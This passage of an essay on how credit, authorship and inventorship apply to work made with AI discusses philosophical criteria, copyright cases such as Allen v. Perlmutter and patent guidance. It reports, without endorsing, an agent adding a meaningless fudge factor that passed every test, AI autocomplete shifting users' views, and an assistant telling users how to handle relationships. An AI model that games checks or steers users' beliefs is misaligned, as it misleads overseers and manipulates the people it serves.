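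Cao proposes four conditions for a person's reasons to control a creative work. The reasons must be able to form and change over time, the person must reflect on those changes, the changes must alter the course of the work, and the person must be able to reject the system's direction and start a new one.

To see how these conditions work, suppose the user is illustrating a story in which the cat has inherited its owner's boots. The first image shows a cheerful cat in boots that fit. The user realizes that the boots should be too big because they belonged to a person, a reason the user didn't have when writing the prompt. They consider whether big boots suit the story or are merely funny, and decide they suit it. They then ask for bigger boots and, for the same reason, a sadder cat. If the generator keeps returning boots that fit, they need some way to overrule it, such as giving it a sketch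 to follow. A user who kept the first image and later explained that the well-fitting boots expressed the cat's confidence would meet none of the conditions.

Similarly, a participant in *Who Shaped What?* chose yellow boots for a picture after the AI had generated a yellow dress. The dress inspired the color, but the participant still regarded the boots as their own decision. That view is hard to reconcile with a theory that requires the intention to come before the AI's output, but Cao's conditions allow it as long as the participant considered the idea rather than adopting it without thought.

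The last condition depends partly on the software. Two users with equally good reasons could get different amounts of credit if one user's generator responded to corrections and the other's kept returning to its default style. This is probably correct, though it may seem unfair to the second user, because reasons that never affected the picture are not part of what shaped it.

Cao also keeps a minimal version of tracing, which requires an identifiable person who understands the AI's role and can answer for the key choices. Cao intends the conditions to be necessary but not sufficient for authorship, and offers no way to measure how far someone meets them.

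### Unowned judgment

Ye is more concerned with who will answer for a judgment than with whose reasons produced it. Ye calls an evaluation, claim, decision or creative direction an "unowned judgment" if AI has shaped it and it enters important work without anyone who can answer for its consequences. Detecting AI use, as the machine-learning conference ICML tried to do with its peer reviewers in 2026, doesn't solve this problem because it can't show whether a reviewer can defend the review.

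Ye instead proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution would list the decisions that need an owner, and for each one a particular person would have to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. For a peer reviewer, these could include whether the paper is new, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it; for a journalist, how to frame the facts and how to interpret a source. Nobody would have to keep a complete record of prompts and edits.

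At the water utility, one checkpoint would surely concern the cause of the rise in losses. Ben could pass it, but so could his manager if she spent an afternoon studying the finished report and the meter data, although she had no part in correcting the draft. Passing a checkpoint therefore shows that someone can answer for a judgment, which is useful for accountability and oversight, but not that they deserve credit for making it.

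Checkpoints could also become a formality. A reviewer who let an AI write the objections can let it write the explanation too. Requiring reviewers to respond to challenges offers some protection if someone asks questions they haven't prepared for. Ye's paper is a short position paper, and nobody has tested whether such checkpoints work.

### Three interventions in a physics project

The galaxy software project is well suited to the counterfactual test because Nguyen recorded the problems in detail. Nguyen lists fifteen and reports that the agent solved ten alone and two with a hint. The other three needed the physicist, and Nguyen argues that those interventions should count for more than the agent's far larger volume of work.

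In one intervention, the physicist replaced the program's design. The agent's version relied on formulas that assumed the damping was the same in every direction, while the new version calculated the clustering at a range of angles and combined the results. In another, the physicist rejected the factor of 0.27. In the third, the physicist identified the correct formula to replace it.

The redesign passes the counterfactual test. The agent had kept its old design until the physicist, Nguyen, gave a reason from physics, and the new design followed directly from that reason. Nguyen had also asked a different AI tool for a similar calculation the day before, which is some independent evidence that the idea was Nguyen's.

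Nguyen's rejection of the factor also qualifies. No test would have led to its removal, since the program passed them all. Nguyen said the number had no meaning in the theory, and this seems to have been the real reason, because Nguyen accepted other adjustable numbers in the same calculation, each of which represents a physical effect. The project had a written rule against "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary parameter in an existing formula, so someone still had to notice that the result broke the rule.

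It is less clear whether the three interventions outweighed everything else. The count is a little arbitrary, because Nguyen's table combines the rejection of the factor and the correct formula in one entry, and the ten entries credited to the agent alone include its introduction of the factor, which was a mistake rather than a repair. The physicist also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, and Nguyen observed no case where the physicist's intuition was wrong. An equally thorough search for human mistakes might have revealed some.

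It is also unclear which part of the physicist's help mattered. The agent was working from an older program that contained two versions of the calculation, and it had already found both and chosen the simpler one. Telling the agent to try the other version, without mentioning any physics, might have been enough, but Nguyen did not test this.

The main difficulty is that irreplaceability depends on which replacements we count. Nguyen considers the agent's repairs replaceable because any capable coding agent could have made them, and the physicist's interventions irreplaceable because no agent in the study could have. But another cosmologist could presumably have made those interventions, since the correct treatment of damping was already in the older program. Both contributions were therefore replaceable if we count human replacements, and both were necessary if we allow no replacements, since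 the program would not have worked without the agent's repairs either.

So the case shows that a few of the physicist's judgments were decisive. But the claim that they deserve more credit than everything else also depends on a view about which replacements matter, and that cannot be settled from any development log. People can agree about what happened and still weigh it differently. When Kim and colleagues had two graduate students review the same records of how students had used AI for an assignment, they found broadly similar patterns, but one gave a student a score of 0 and the other kept the original score of 100.

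### Reasons invented afterwards

People can make up reasons afterwards, even for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better answer from pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

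People can also be wrong about choices they did make. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with.

Cao replies that a reason counts only if it made a difference while the work was in progress. This makes the quality of the explanation much less important. If Ben rejected the first draft because it ignored the meters, he should also reject other drafts that ignore them, and a colleague can check this by giving him one. Records made during the work can also help.

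Wu's result is also weaker evidence against crediting judgment than it may seem. The participants were judging unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake, and people notice such swaps more often when the choices concern their moral views. Some of Wu's participants even gave reasons that fitted their original choice without reporting the swap. Still, the experiment is a problem for crediting endorsement in particular, because when a person only approves something and says why, the only evidence of their judgment is often that explanation, which is weak evidence.

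### Choosing from a menu

A person who picks one of three options offered by an AI system has exercised some judgment, but perhaps not much. In *Who Shaped What?*, 14 of the 20 participants rated their creative contribution lower when the AI suggested edits than when they began the edits themselves, and the median fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. The images and goals also differed between the two tasks, which may explain part of the drop. One participant described the role as "my job is to approve or disapprove". Others felt that choosing among the suggestions and making the last revision was a real contribution. Copyright law has its own rules on when selection counts.

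How much a person contributes by selecting an option depends on the standard they apply. Picking one of the three options adds very little if they would have been happy with any of them. It adds more if they compare the options with a clear idea of what the picture needs and would have turned down all three if none had fitted. Cao suggests that creators ask themselves whether they could propose a direction the system did not offer.

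The number of interactions doesn't reflect this difference. The software in the image study scored each region of a picture by adding up the user's chat messages, previews, requests for similar options, rejections and accepted edits. Two participants described similar amounts of effort in correcting the AI. One believed the repeated corrections had shaped the result and spoke of "doing the heavy lifting". The other struggled with a road, gave up and accepted the AI's version with the words "you win", and credited the road mainly to the AI.

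### Standards that come from the AI

A person may judge carefully by a standard that the AI gave them. Kim and colleagues found that users often added new requirements after seeing something the AI had produced. This is usually harmless and is how people learn from any draft, but the influence can go unnoticed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about social issues while an AI assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their own attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. In the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" and said few people realize it is happening.

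Sometimes people hand over the judgment openly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. In some, Claude called a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. However, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to do so, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the judgment was their own.

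Cao replies that nobody forms standards alone. Artists learn theirs from teachers, friends, markets and traditions, and we still credit them. For Cao, credit depends on whether a person can question an outside influence and reject it if necessary. This is a good answer when the person knows about the influence. For example, if a language model suggests that Ben check for seasonal changes in water use, and he sees why that matters, the standard becomes his.

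The reply doesn't help with influences that people don't notice, because they can't question them. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the decision process be the person's own seems right for these cases, since it excludes manipulation. It also exposes a gap in the counterfactual test, because a writer who has absorbed an AI's bias may change the text for the reason they give, and so pass both parts of the test. To close the gap, we would have to ask whether the writer would keep the standard after learning where it came from, which is hard to answer about almost anyone's standards, with or without AI.

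### When the AI has good judgment

AI systems are increasingly good at judgment, even though it may look like the part of the work that remains for humans. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), some AI pairs had complementary roles. An evaluator scored the proposed solutions for creativity, and the pair revised until a solution scored 10 out of 10. An AI can therefore reject and redirect work as well as produce it. The agent in Nguyen's project failed to question its own design, but Nguyen leaves open whether a more capable agent would question its design without help.

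A defender of the judgment-based criterion can accept all of this, because the criterion doesn't assume that people judge better than machines. If the model had noticed the new meters and discarded the draft about pipes by itself, Ben would deserve less credit for the report. He might still have chosen the task or set the standard, as the researchers did for the AI pairs when they wrote the task and made a score of 10 the goal. As AI improves, the credit people can honestly claim for a particular piece of work may become quite small.

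Good AI judgment creates a different problem for oversight. A reviewer with worse judgment than the system can still change the result for a reason they sincerely hold, but the change will often make the result worse. Passing the counterfactual test therefore shows that the reviewer had influence, but not that their influence is desirable.

### Managers and the people who do the work

If credit follows judgment, a manager who tells an analyst to "find out why losses rose" and later approves the report might seem to deserve most of the credit, because the manager set the aim and endorsed the result while the analyst only did the work. AI makes this worry more pressing because it puts every user in a similar position to the manager. In Kim and colleagues' study, a participant who had planned a trip with a language model agreed with the final plan but admitted, "I didn't necessarily make the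 micro decisions".

The judgment criterion doesn't rank large decisions above small ones. An analyst who decides how to treat readings from a broken meter makes a judgment, has a reason for it and may change the conclusion. A manager who has the final word but would have signed the report regardless of its contents doesn't meet the criterion. Applied properly, it should often favor the analyst.

Institutions that credit judgment risk favoring managers, who tend to make their decisions in meetings and memos where others can see them, while an analyst's decisions are hard to see in the finished work. Managers may also be more practiced at explaining themselves. Cao accepts judgments that a person can't put into words, such as a sense that something is wrong with a picture, if they appear consistently in what the person rejects and changes. A checkpoint that relies on spoken explanations could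 easily miss these judgments.

The criterion leaves out people whose work involves little judgment, such as someone who spends three weeks copying meter readings from paper forms without a mistake. Ben needs the readings for his report, but the person who copied them decided nothing about its content.

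## Copyright law: labor, creative choice and control

English and American courts used to protect street directories and similar lists because somebody had worked hard to compile them. Someone who spent three weeks copying meter readings for a report might once have earned a copyright that way. Courts later began to require creative choices instead. For pictures made with AI, the U.S. Copyright Office is stricter and asks whether the person's choices determined what the picture looks like.

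### From labor to creative choice

In *Kelly v Morris* (1866), the publisher of a London street directory sued a rival who had copied from it. The judge held that the rival had to collect the information again, just as someone writing a road book "must count the milestones for himself". Later English courts looked for skill, labor and judgment, but did not always require a particular one. In *Walter v Lane* (1900), the House of Lords held that newspaper reporters counted as authors for their shorthand reports of a politician's speeches, although the words were his. In *Ladbroke v William Hill* (1964), the House of Lords protected a football betting coupon, partly because the bookmaker had put so much work and thought into choosing the bets.

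Even then, labor was not always enough for copyright. In *Interlego v Tyco* (1988), the Privy Council said that copying a painting well takes great skill and judgment, but that nobody would call the copy an original work.

The American version of the labor rule was called "sweat of the brow". The classic statement of it comes from a 1922 case about a directory of jewelers' trademarks, in which the court said that someone who walks through a town writing down the inhabitants' names and addresses becomes the author of that material. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had refused to license its white pages to Feist, which published a directory for a larger area. Feist copied them anyway, and 1,309 of its listings matched Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to catch copiers.

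Rural lost its copyright claim against Feist, even though it had compiled the phone listings that Feist copied. Names and phone numbers are facts, which have no author, and alphabetical order was too obvious to count as creative. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor admitted that this may seem unfair to the compiler, but wrote that copyright exists to promote knowledge and art, not to reward labor. Copyright requires very little creativity, and most works have enough.

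In *CCH v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), legal publishers sued a library that photocopied their case reports for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada considered labor too low a standard for copyright and creativity too high, so it required "skill and judgment". Skill means using one's knowledge or practiced ability, and judgment means forming an opinion by comparing possible options. Changing the font of a text would be too trivial to qualify. The publishers' case summaries did qualify, but the library still won because its copying was fair. This is probably the closest that a national copyright test comes to a judgment-based criterion.

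EU copyright law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could qualify, because writers create through the choice, order and combination of words. In *Painer* (2011), a case about a school photographer's portraits, the court said that a photographer can make "free and creative choices" before taking the picture (background, pose and lighting), while taking it (framing and angle) and afterward (developing or editing). In *Football Dataco* (2012), it held that the considerable labor and skill of drawing up football fixture lists could not justify copyright unless they also produced something original.

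Good judgment can fail this test as well. An engineer who works out the only safe width for a pipe has judged well, but technical requirements left no room for a free choice. British courts now use the European test too. In *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal said the lower court judge had been wrong to look for skill and labor.

### What remains of effort and investment

European compilers still have some protection. The EU's 1996 Database Directive created a separate 15-year right for anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. No creativity is necessary, and money counts as much as labor. The water utility might have this right in a large collection of meter readings, because it paid for the three weeks of copying.

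The EU's database right has narrowed over time. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that only investment in collecting existing data counts, not investment in creating data. The Data Act of 2023 also excludes data generated by connected devices, which probably includes the readings a smart meter sends automatically.

Britain has an unusual rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and the copyright lasts 50 years. That could be the person who paid for the system, programmed it or typed the prompt. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a judge applied the rule to the on-screen images in a pool video game and chose the game's designer over the player, who had contributed no artistic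 skill or labor. A player's moves are not much like a prompt, so the case gives only a little guidance on who would be the author of AI-generated work.

It is also hard to see how a work with no human author could be an author's own intellectual creation. The rule was still in force when the British government asked, in a consultation that opened in December 2024, whether to keep, clarify or abolish it.

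### The human author

The United States has no such rule. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture, naming the Creativity Machine, a program he had built, as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The court noted that an American copyright generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death and that some of the author's rights can pass to a widow, widower or children. Such provisions make sense only if authors are human. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

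The ruling left two questions open. As *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) explains, Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The court did not consider this argument because he had not properly raised it before the Office. It also declined to say how much a person must contribute when the application names a human author, which is the question for Ana and nearly everyone else who uses AI.

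### Prompts, drawings and arrangements

In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office published a report on whether work made with AI can be copyrighted. About half of the more than 10,000 public comments it had received beforehand addressed this subject. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the announcement of the report, gives the test as whether "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". Prompts alone do not meet this test, which concerns control over expression.

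The reason is that copyright law has long distinguished ideas from expression. Anyone may write about a boy who goes to a school for wizards, but may not copy another author's sentences about one. The Office treats a prompt as a statement of ideas, which the AI system then expresses in one of many possible ways. Better prompts state the ideas more fully, but the system still fills in what they leave out.

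Writing more prompts doesn't strengthen a copyright claim either. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* quotes the report as saying that "the time, expense, or effort" of revising prompts is irrelevant, which applies *Feist* to AI. The Office compares repeated prompting to "re-rolling" dice. It says that the user gets more outputs to select from but no more control over the process, in a passage that Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes and criticizes.

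Some commenters asked why Jackson Pollock should be considered an author if Ana is not, since he could not predict exactly where his paint would land either. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office replied that authorship depends on how much control a person has, not on how predictable the result is. Pollock chose the colors and moved his own arm, so he remained mainly responsible for carrying out the idea.

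One way people can still get a copyright when they use AI is to give the system something they made themselves. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with rosebuds by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture, *Rose Enigma*. The U.S. Copyright Office registered what remained visible of the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the position of the leaves, but not the realistic surfaces or the lighting.

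A person can also claim copyright for arranging AI material. Kashtanova made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with images from Midjourney. The US Copyright Office accepted a copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the images, but not in the images themselves, although Kashtanova reported using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. So selection counts when it combines several things into a new whole. Choosing one picture out of 600 may take better judgment, but it leaves the picture as the machine made it.

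A third way is to change the output, if the changes are creative enough. Kent Keirsey, who runs an AI image software company, made about 35 edits to one image, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, using a tool that regenerates only a chosen region. In January 2025 the Office registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the parts. Effort alone would not easily explain why 35 edits succeeded when hundreds of prompts for *Zarya* had failed.

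### Allen v. Perlmutter

The Office's position on prompts is now being tested in court for the first time, in a case over Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made using at least 624 prompts. The picture won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition in 2022. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that Allen says he spent more than 100 hours on it.

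In a January 2026 court filing, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office describes how Allen worked. Each time he entered a prompt, Midjourney returned four images. He then used a feature that makes four variations of a chosen image, and accepted one. After enlarging it, he corrected flaws and adjusted details in Photoshop, then enlarged it again with another AI program.

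Allen applied for a copyright in the whole picture in September 2022 without mentioning AI. The U.S. Copyright Office found out because the prize had made national news, and asked to see the prompts. Allen refused, comparing this to explaining a magic trick, and said only that they covered the subject, tone, colors, composition and style, among other things. The examiner agreed that Allen had added some creative work of his own, and offered to consider registering the picture if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application. Its Review Board upheld the refusal in September 2023 in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023). Allen sued a year later.

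The dispute is therefore about how much of the picture Allen can own. He could probably have registered his Photoshop changes. But the edited picture has nearly the same people, poses, composition and lighting as Midjourney's version, so anyone could still have copied most of what won the prize.

IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarizes Allen's August 2025 motion. Allen argues that a work has needed only a spark of creativity since *Feist*, and that it is hard to find none in a picture that beat other artists' work. He also argues that the Copyright Act doesn't limit the tools authors may use, so the Office should not police their methods, and that photographers have always benefited from luck. Even by the Office's own criteria, he says, he determined the picture's genre, tone, colors and style. Law professor Edward Lee filed a supporting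 brief, arguing that copyright has always made room for new ways to create.

The Copyright Office answers that its Review Board found most of the picture's creative expression came from Midjourney, not that the picture lacked creativity. A collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one does not become the painter, even if the collector has excellent taste and spends months on it.

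Long before AI, courts had to decide whether someone who instructed others could be an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data, but she wrote none of the code, and the court did not accept her as an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and the court did not accept him as an author either. However, in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who had a printing firm combine several maps into one could be the author without drawing anything, because he directed the work in specific detail and the printers only carried it out. Applied to AI, this reasoning allows a person to be an author by giving instructions, provided that the instructions leave almost nothing to decide.

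Midjourney's own documentation at the time showed that prompts left much of an image undetermined. The company advised users to keep prompts short, told them that anything they left out would be randomized, and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office also cites a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears, which returned four quite different bunnies. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

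### Do many attempts show a lack of control?

Allen's 624 prompts do not help his claim as a measure of effort, and the Office uses them as evidence against him. It reasons that he would not have needed so many attempts if he had controlled what Midjourney drew.

Needing many attempts can be a sign of little control. If each attempt has the same small chance *p* of producing an acceptable picture, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Someone who needs 624 probably had a chance of well under 1 percent each time and was mostly relying on luck. But *p* depends on the user's standards as well as on the system. A user who would accept any pleasant opera scene might stop after three attempts, with no more control than Allen had. A novelist with high standards might rewrite a sentence 50 times despite having complete control over it. Allen also says that he revised his prompts as he went along,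 so *p* may have risen.

The number of attempts is therefore weak evidence until we know what each attempt changed. Here the Office has a better argument. It says that nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. The novelist keeps the good half of a sentence and works on the rest. Allen, at each stage, could accept the whole image or reject it and try again. (This leaves out the variations feature, which did carry the general style and composition of one image over to the next four.)

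Allen also made his case harder to prove by refusing to disclose his prompts. His lawsuit says he asked for women in Victorian dresses, space helmets, an audience and a window with a view of the outer world. The Office points out that the description he gave the examiner did not specify the number of people, the particular dresses or the background. In a case like this, the court normally considers only the evidence the Office had and is supposed to defer to the Office's findings of fact. The Office says that even if Allen wins, the court can only order it to reconsider the application.

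The ruling may also have little bearing on pictures made today. In a footnote, the Office excludes newer models, released from early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. With these, Ana could keep a picture she likes and ask for the cat to face left, then for a darker coat, then for a smaller moon, with each prompt building on the ones before. She would determine more of the picture, though the system would still determine exactly how the cat looks from the left. The 2025 report had already accepted that prompts might be enough if future technology gave users close control over the result, but it didn't specify how close.

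On July 7, 2026, Romano Law described the case as still undecided. The law firm McBrayer had expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year.

### The comparison with photography

Critics of the Copyright Office usually begin by comparing image generators to cameras, since both produce a detailed picture after a person has done very little. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had sold unauthorized copies of Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph has no author, because the camera merely records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the picture came from Sarony's own "original mental conception" because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression.

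Both sides now rely on this case. Allen argues that it makes authorship depend on creative choices, whoever or whatever carries them out, and that assistants may have helped Sarony stage the scene and operate the camera. The Office answers that the Court never considered any assistants, and that Sarony's choices were visible in the picture in a way that a request for a certain tone or style is not. Allen told Midjourney what kind of scene he wanted but did not arrange its elements himself, as Sarony did with the draperies.

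Sarony's portrait is an easy case for the Office because he controlled so much. Ordinary snapshots are harder. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Judge Learned Hand's 1921 statement that "no photograph, however simple, can be unaffected by the personal influence of the author". (He was deciding the same dispute over jewelers' trademarks that led to the classic statement of sweat of the brow a year later.) On that view, a tourist who takes one second to photograph a waterfall with a phone gets a copyright, while Allen gets none in Midjourney's image after 100 hours. The difference in hours is no objection to this result if effort is legally irrelevant, but the tourist hasn't exercised much judgment or arranged anything either.

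The best reply is that even the tourist's few choices determine what the picture shows. The photograph would have been different from two steps to the left, and another person in the same place at the same moment would have taken nearly the same picture. A prompt doesn't determine the picture in this way, since the same words can produce a dozen different pictures of an owl. A photographer's copyright also covers only what the photographer contributed. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), the photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter on his back outside a church. He could not claim the pose, the clothes or the church, because he had only found them.

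I don't think this fully defeats the comparison, since a photographer may also rely heavily on selection. A wildlife photographer can leave a camera running for a week and keep the one frame in which a fox looks up. She chose the place and the lens but didn't control the fox or the light, and choosing that frame is much like choosing one image out of 600. Allen similarly argues that authors may adopt accidents as their own. He cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which a court remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could keep the resulting slip and own it. The Office replies that the engraver's own hand at least made the slip, and that someone who approves another's work can't adopt it in this way.

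The Copyright Office accepts that a person who works closely with a human artist may become a joint author, because they can oversee, direct and understand the artist's contribution. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the Office does not clearly explain why a user with enough influence over the final result could not oversee and direct an AI system in the same way. Sookman also objects to the Office's rejection of prompts as a category. If authorship depends on the facts of each case, as the Office says elsewhere, some very detailed prompts should at least have a chance of qualifying.

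The Office's own brief also contains a tension. To show that effort is irrelevant, it quotes rulings based only on the finished work, not how it was made. But nobody could tell from Allen's picture who had decided on the dresses, and the Office refused the application because of what it knew about the process. Allen's complaint about policing methods is fair to that extent. Still, any rule about authorship sometimes has to take the process into account, because a copied drawing can look exactly like an original.

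### Good judgment without copyright

A person can have excellent judgment and still fail the test of control over expression. Ben's correction about the meters is the most important thing in his report, but it is a claim of fact, which copyright doesn't cover, and the language model wrote the sentences that state it. If he had accepted the mistaken draft about pipes but rewritten every sentence in his own words, he would have a good claim to copyright in the wording, even though the report would be wrong.

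The careful Ana, who rejected 599 images for good reasons, meets the judgment-based criterion and perhaps even Cao's conditions for creative control. But if the generator determined how the cat, the boots and the moon look, the Office would treat her like the Ana who pasted the same prompt all weekend without looking at the results.

Copyright has reason to be stricter than other kinds of credit because it lets the owner stop other people from using the work for a very long time. It should therefore cover only what the owner added. Ana can still deserve praise for the cover, and her client can still pay her for it.

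### China and Japan

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author of a picture of a young woman made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had chosen the prompts, their order and the technical settings, then adjusted them after seeing the first results, and the court regarded these choices as an expression of Li's own taste and judgment. It awarded Li 500 yuan, or about $70, because Liu had used the picture in an online article without permission. On similar facts, the U.S. Copyright Office would probably have said that Li had supplied only ideas.

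Later Chinese courts have asked for evidence of such choices. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected a designer's claim to AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The designer could not reproduce the pictures or provide original records of making them, so the court could not find any individual creative choices. The Beijing Internet Court took the same approach in a case it publicized that September, about a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had kept no records from the time, and the court did not accept a later reconstruction of the process. Requiring original records is a sensible precaution because people readily explain choices they never made, but it can also defeat an honest user who chose carefully and did not save the prompts.

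*General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, guidance published by Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024, directly addresses the number of attempts. Detailed instructions that amount to creative expression make it more likely that the user is the author. The number of attempts makes no difference by itself, but it can support a claim of authorship if the user revised the instructions in response to each result. Choosing one of several outputs doesn't by itself make the user an author, but a person's creative edits to an output can have their own copyright. This guidance would at least distinguish between the two versions of Ana, which the American test does not. The guidance isn't binding on courts, however, and doesn't specify how much revision is enough.

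A Japanese court may soon have to decide whether copyright protects an image made by prompting an AI. In November 2025, newspapers reported that police in Chiba, near Tokyo, had accused a man of using someone else's AI-generated image on a book cover without permission and were sending the case to prosecutors. The person who made the image reportedly said it had taken more than 20,000 prompts. Under guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, that number matters very little without evidence of what changed from one prompt to the next.

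## Scientific authors and inventors

Copyright doesn't cover Ben's realization that the new meters explained the water losses, because it protects wording, not ideas. Patent law instead rewards the person who had the idea for something new, useful and not obvious, even if other people built it, tested it and wrote the description.

### Conception and reduction to practice

American patent law divides inventing into two steps. Conception is forming the idea of the invention, and reduction to practice is making it work, usually by building and testing it. Conception is what makes someone an inventor. Courts define it as having in mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal or research plan is too vague, because the idea must be specific enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research.

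The leading case, *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), concerned AZT, the first drug approved for treating AIDS. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought that AZT might work against HIV, but they could not test it on the live virus. They sent a sample under a code name to government scientists, who had developed a test using human cells and found that the drug worked. Rival drug makers later argued that the government scientists were joint inventors. The court disagreed for five of the six patents, even though the testing took rare skill and mattered greatly to patients. The company's scientists already had the complete idea, including the compound and its use, and had drafted a patent application before the results arrived. They did not need to know that the drug would work to qualify as inventors.

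Effort counts for very little in patent law. Since 1952, the patent statute has provided that the way someone made an invention cannot count against its patentability, so a sudden idea can qualify as readily as the result of ten years in the laboratory. Conception is much closer to judgment, but it doesn't require good reasons. A chemist who picks the right compound on a hunch has conceived the invention as fully as one who worked out why it should succeed.

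In chemistry and biology, a researcher sometimes can't have a definite idea of an invention until an experiment succeeds. Someone trying to isolate a gene, for example, may not know its structure until they have isolated it. Courts then treat conception and reduction to practice as happening together, so the experimental work counts as part of conceiving the invention.

### The Pannu factors and AI

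When several people work on an invention, courts decide who is a joint inventor with three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). Each person must contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice. The contribution must be significant in quality when measured against the whole invention. And the person must do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors. (The first factor mentions reduction to practice, but courts still usually look for a share in the conception.)

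*Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997) illustrates the last factor. Two doctors could not find a suitable material for a balloon catheter they were developing to open blocked arteries. Hess, an engineer at a plastics company, told them about his employer's heat-shrinkable tubing and how to make a balloon from it. The tubing worked, but the court held that Hess was not an inventor, because he had only done what a skilled salesman does in explaining a product. Hess might well pass the counterfactual test for judgment, since his advice had a reason behind it and changed the result, but patent law requires more than influence on the result.

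Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that in February 2024 the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) applied these factors to people who invent with AI. A person had to make a significant contribution, much as if the AI were a colleague, although the AI could not be an inventor. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be enough, but just giving the AI a problem to solve was not.

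In one of the office's examples, engineers at a toy company ask a chatbot to design a remote-control car's transaxle, the part that carries power from the motor to the wheels. If they simply accept the design, they aren't its inventors, even if they build it. If they experiment with the design and change it significantly, they can be the inventors of the changed version.

The USPTO withdrew this approach in November 2025. The office reasons in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) that the Pannu factors only determine which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no potential joint inventor. The office now classes AI with laboratory equipment and research databases, and asks only whether the person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. If two engineers use a chatbot together, the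 Pannu factors still apply to them.

If one engineer asks the chatbot for the transaxle on her own, she has only a goal before it answers, and a goal is not a conception. After studying the answer, she may know every part of the design and be able to describe it exactly, but that leaves open whether she conceived it or only learned it.

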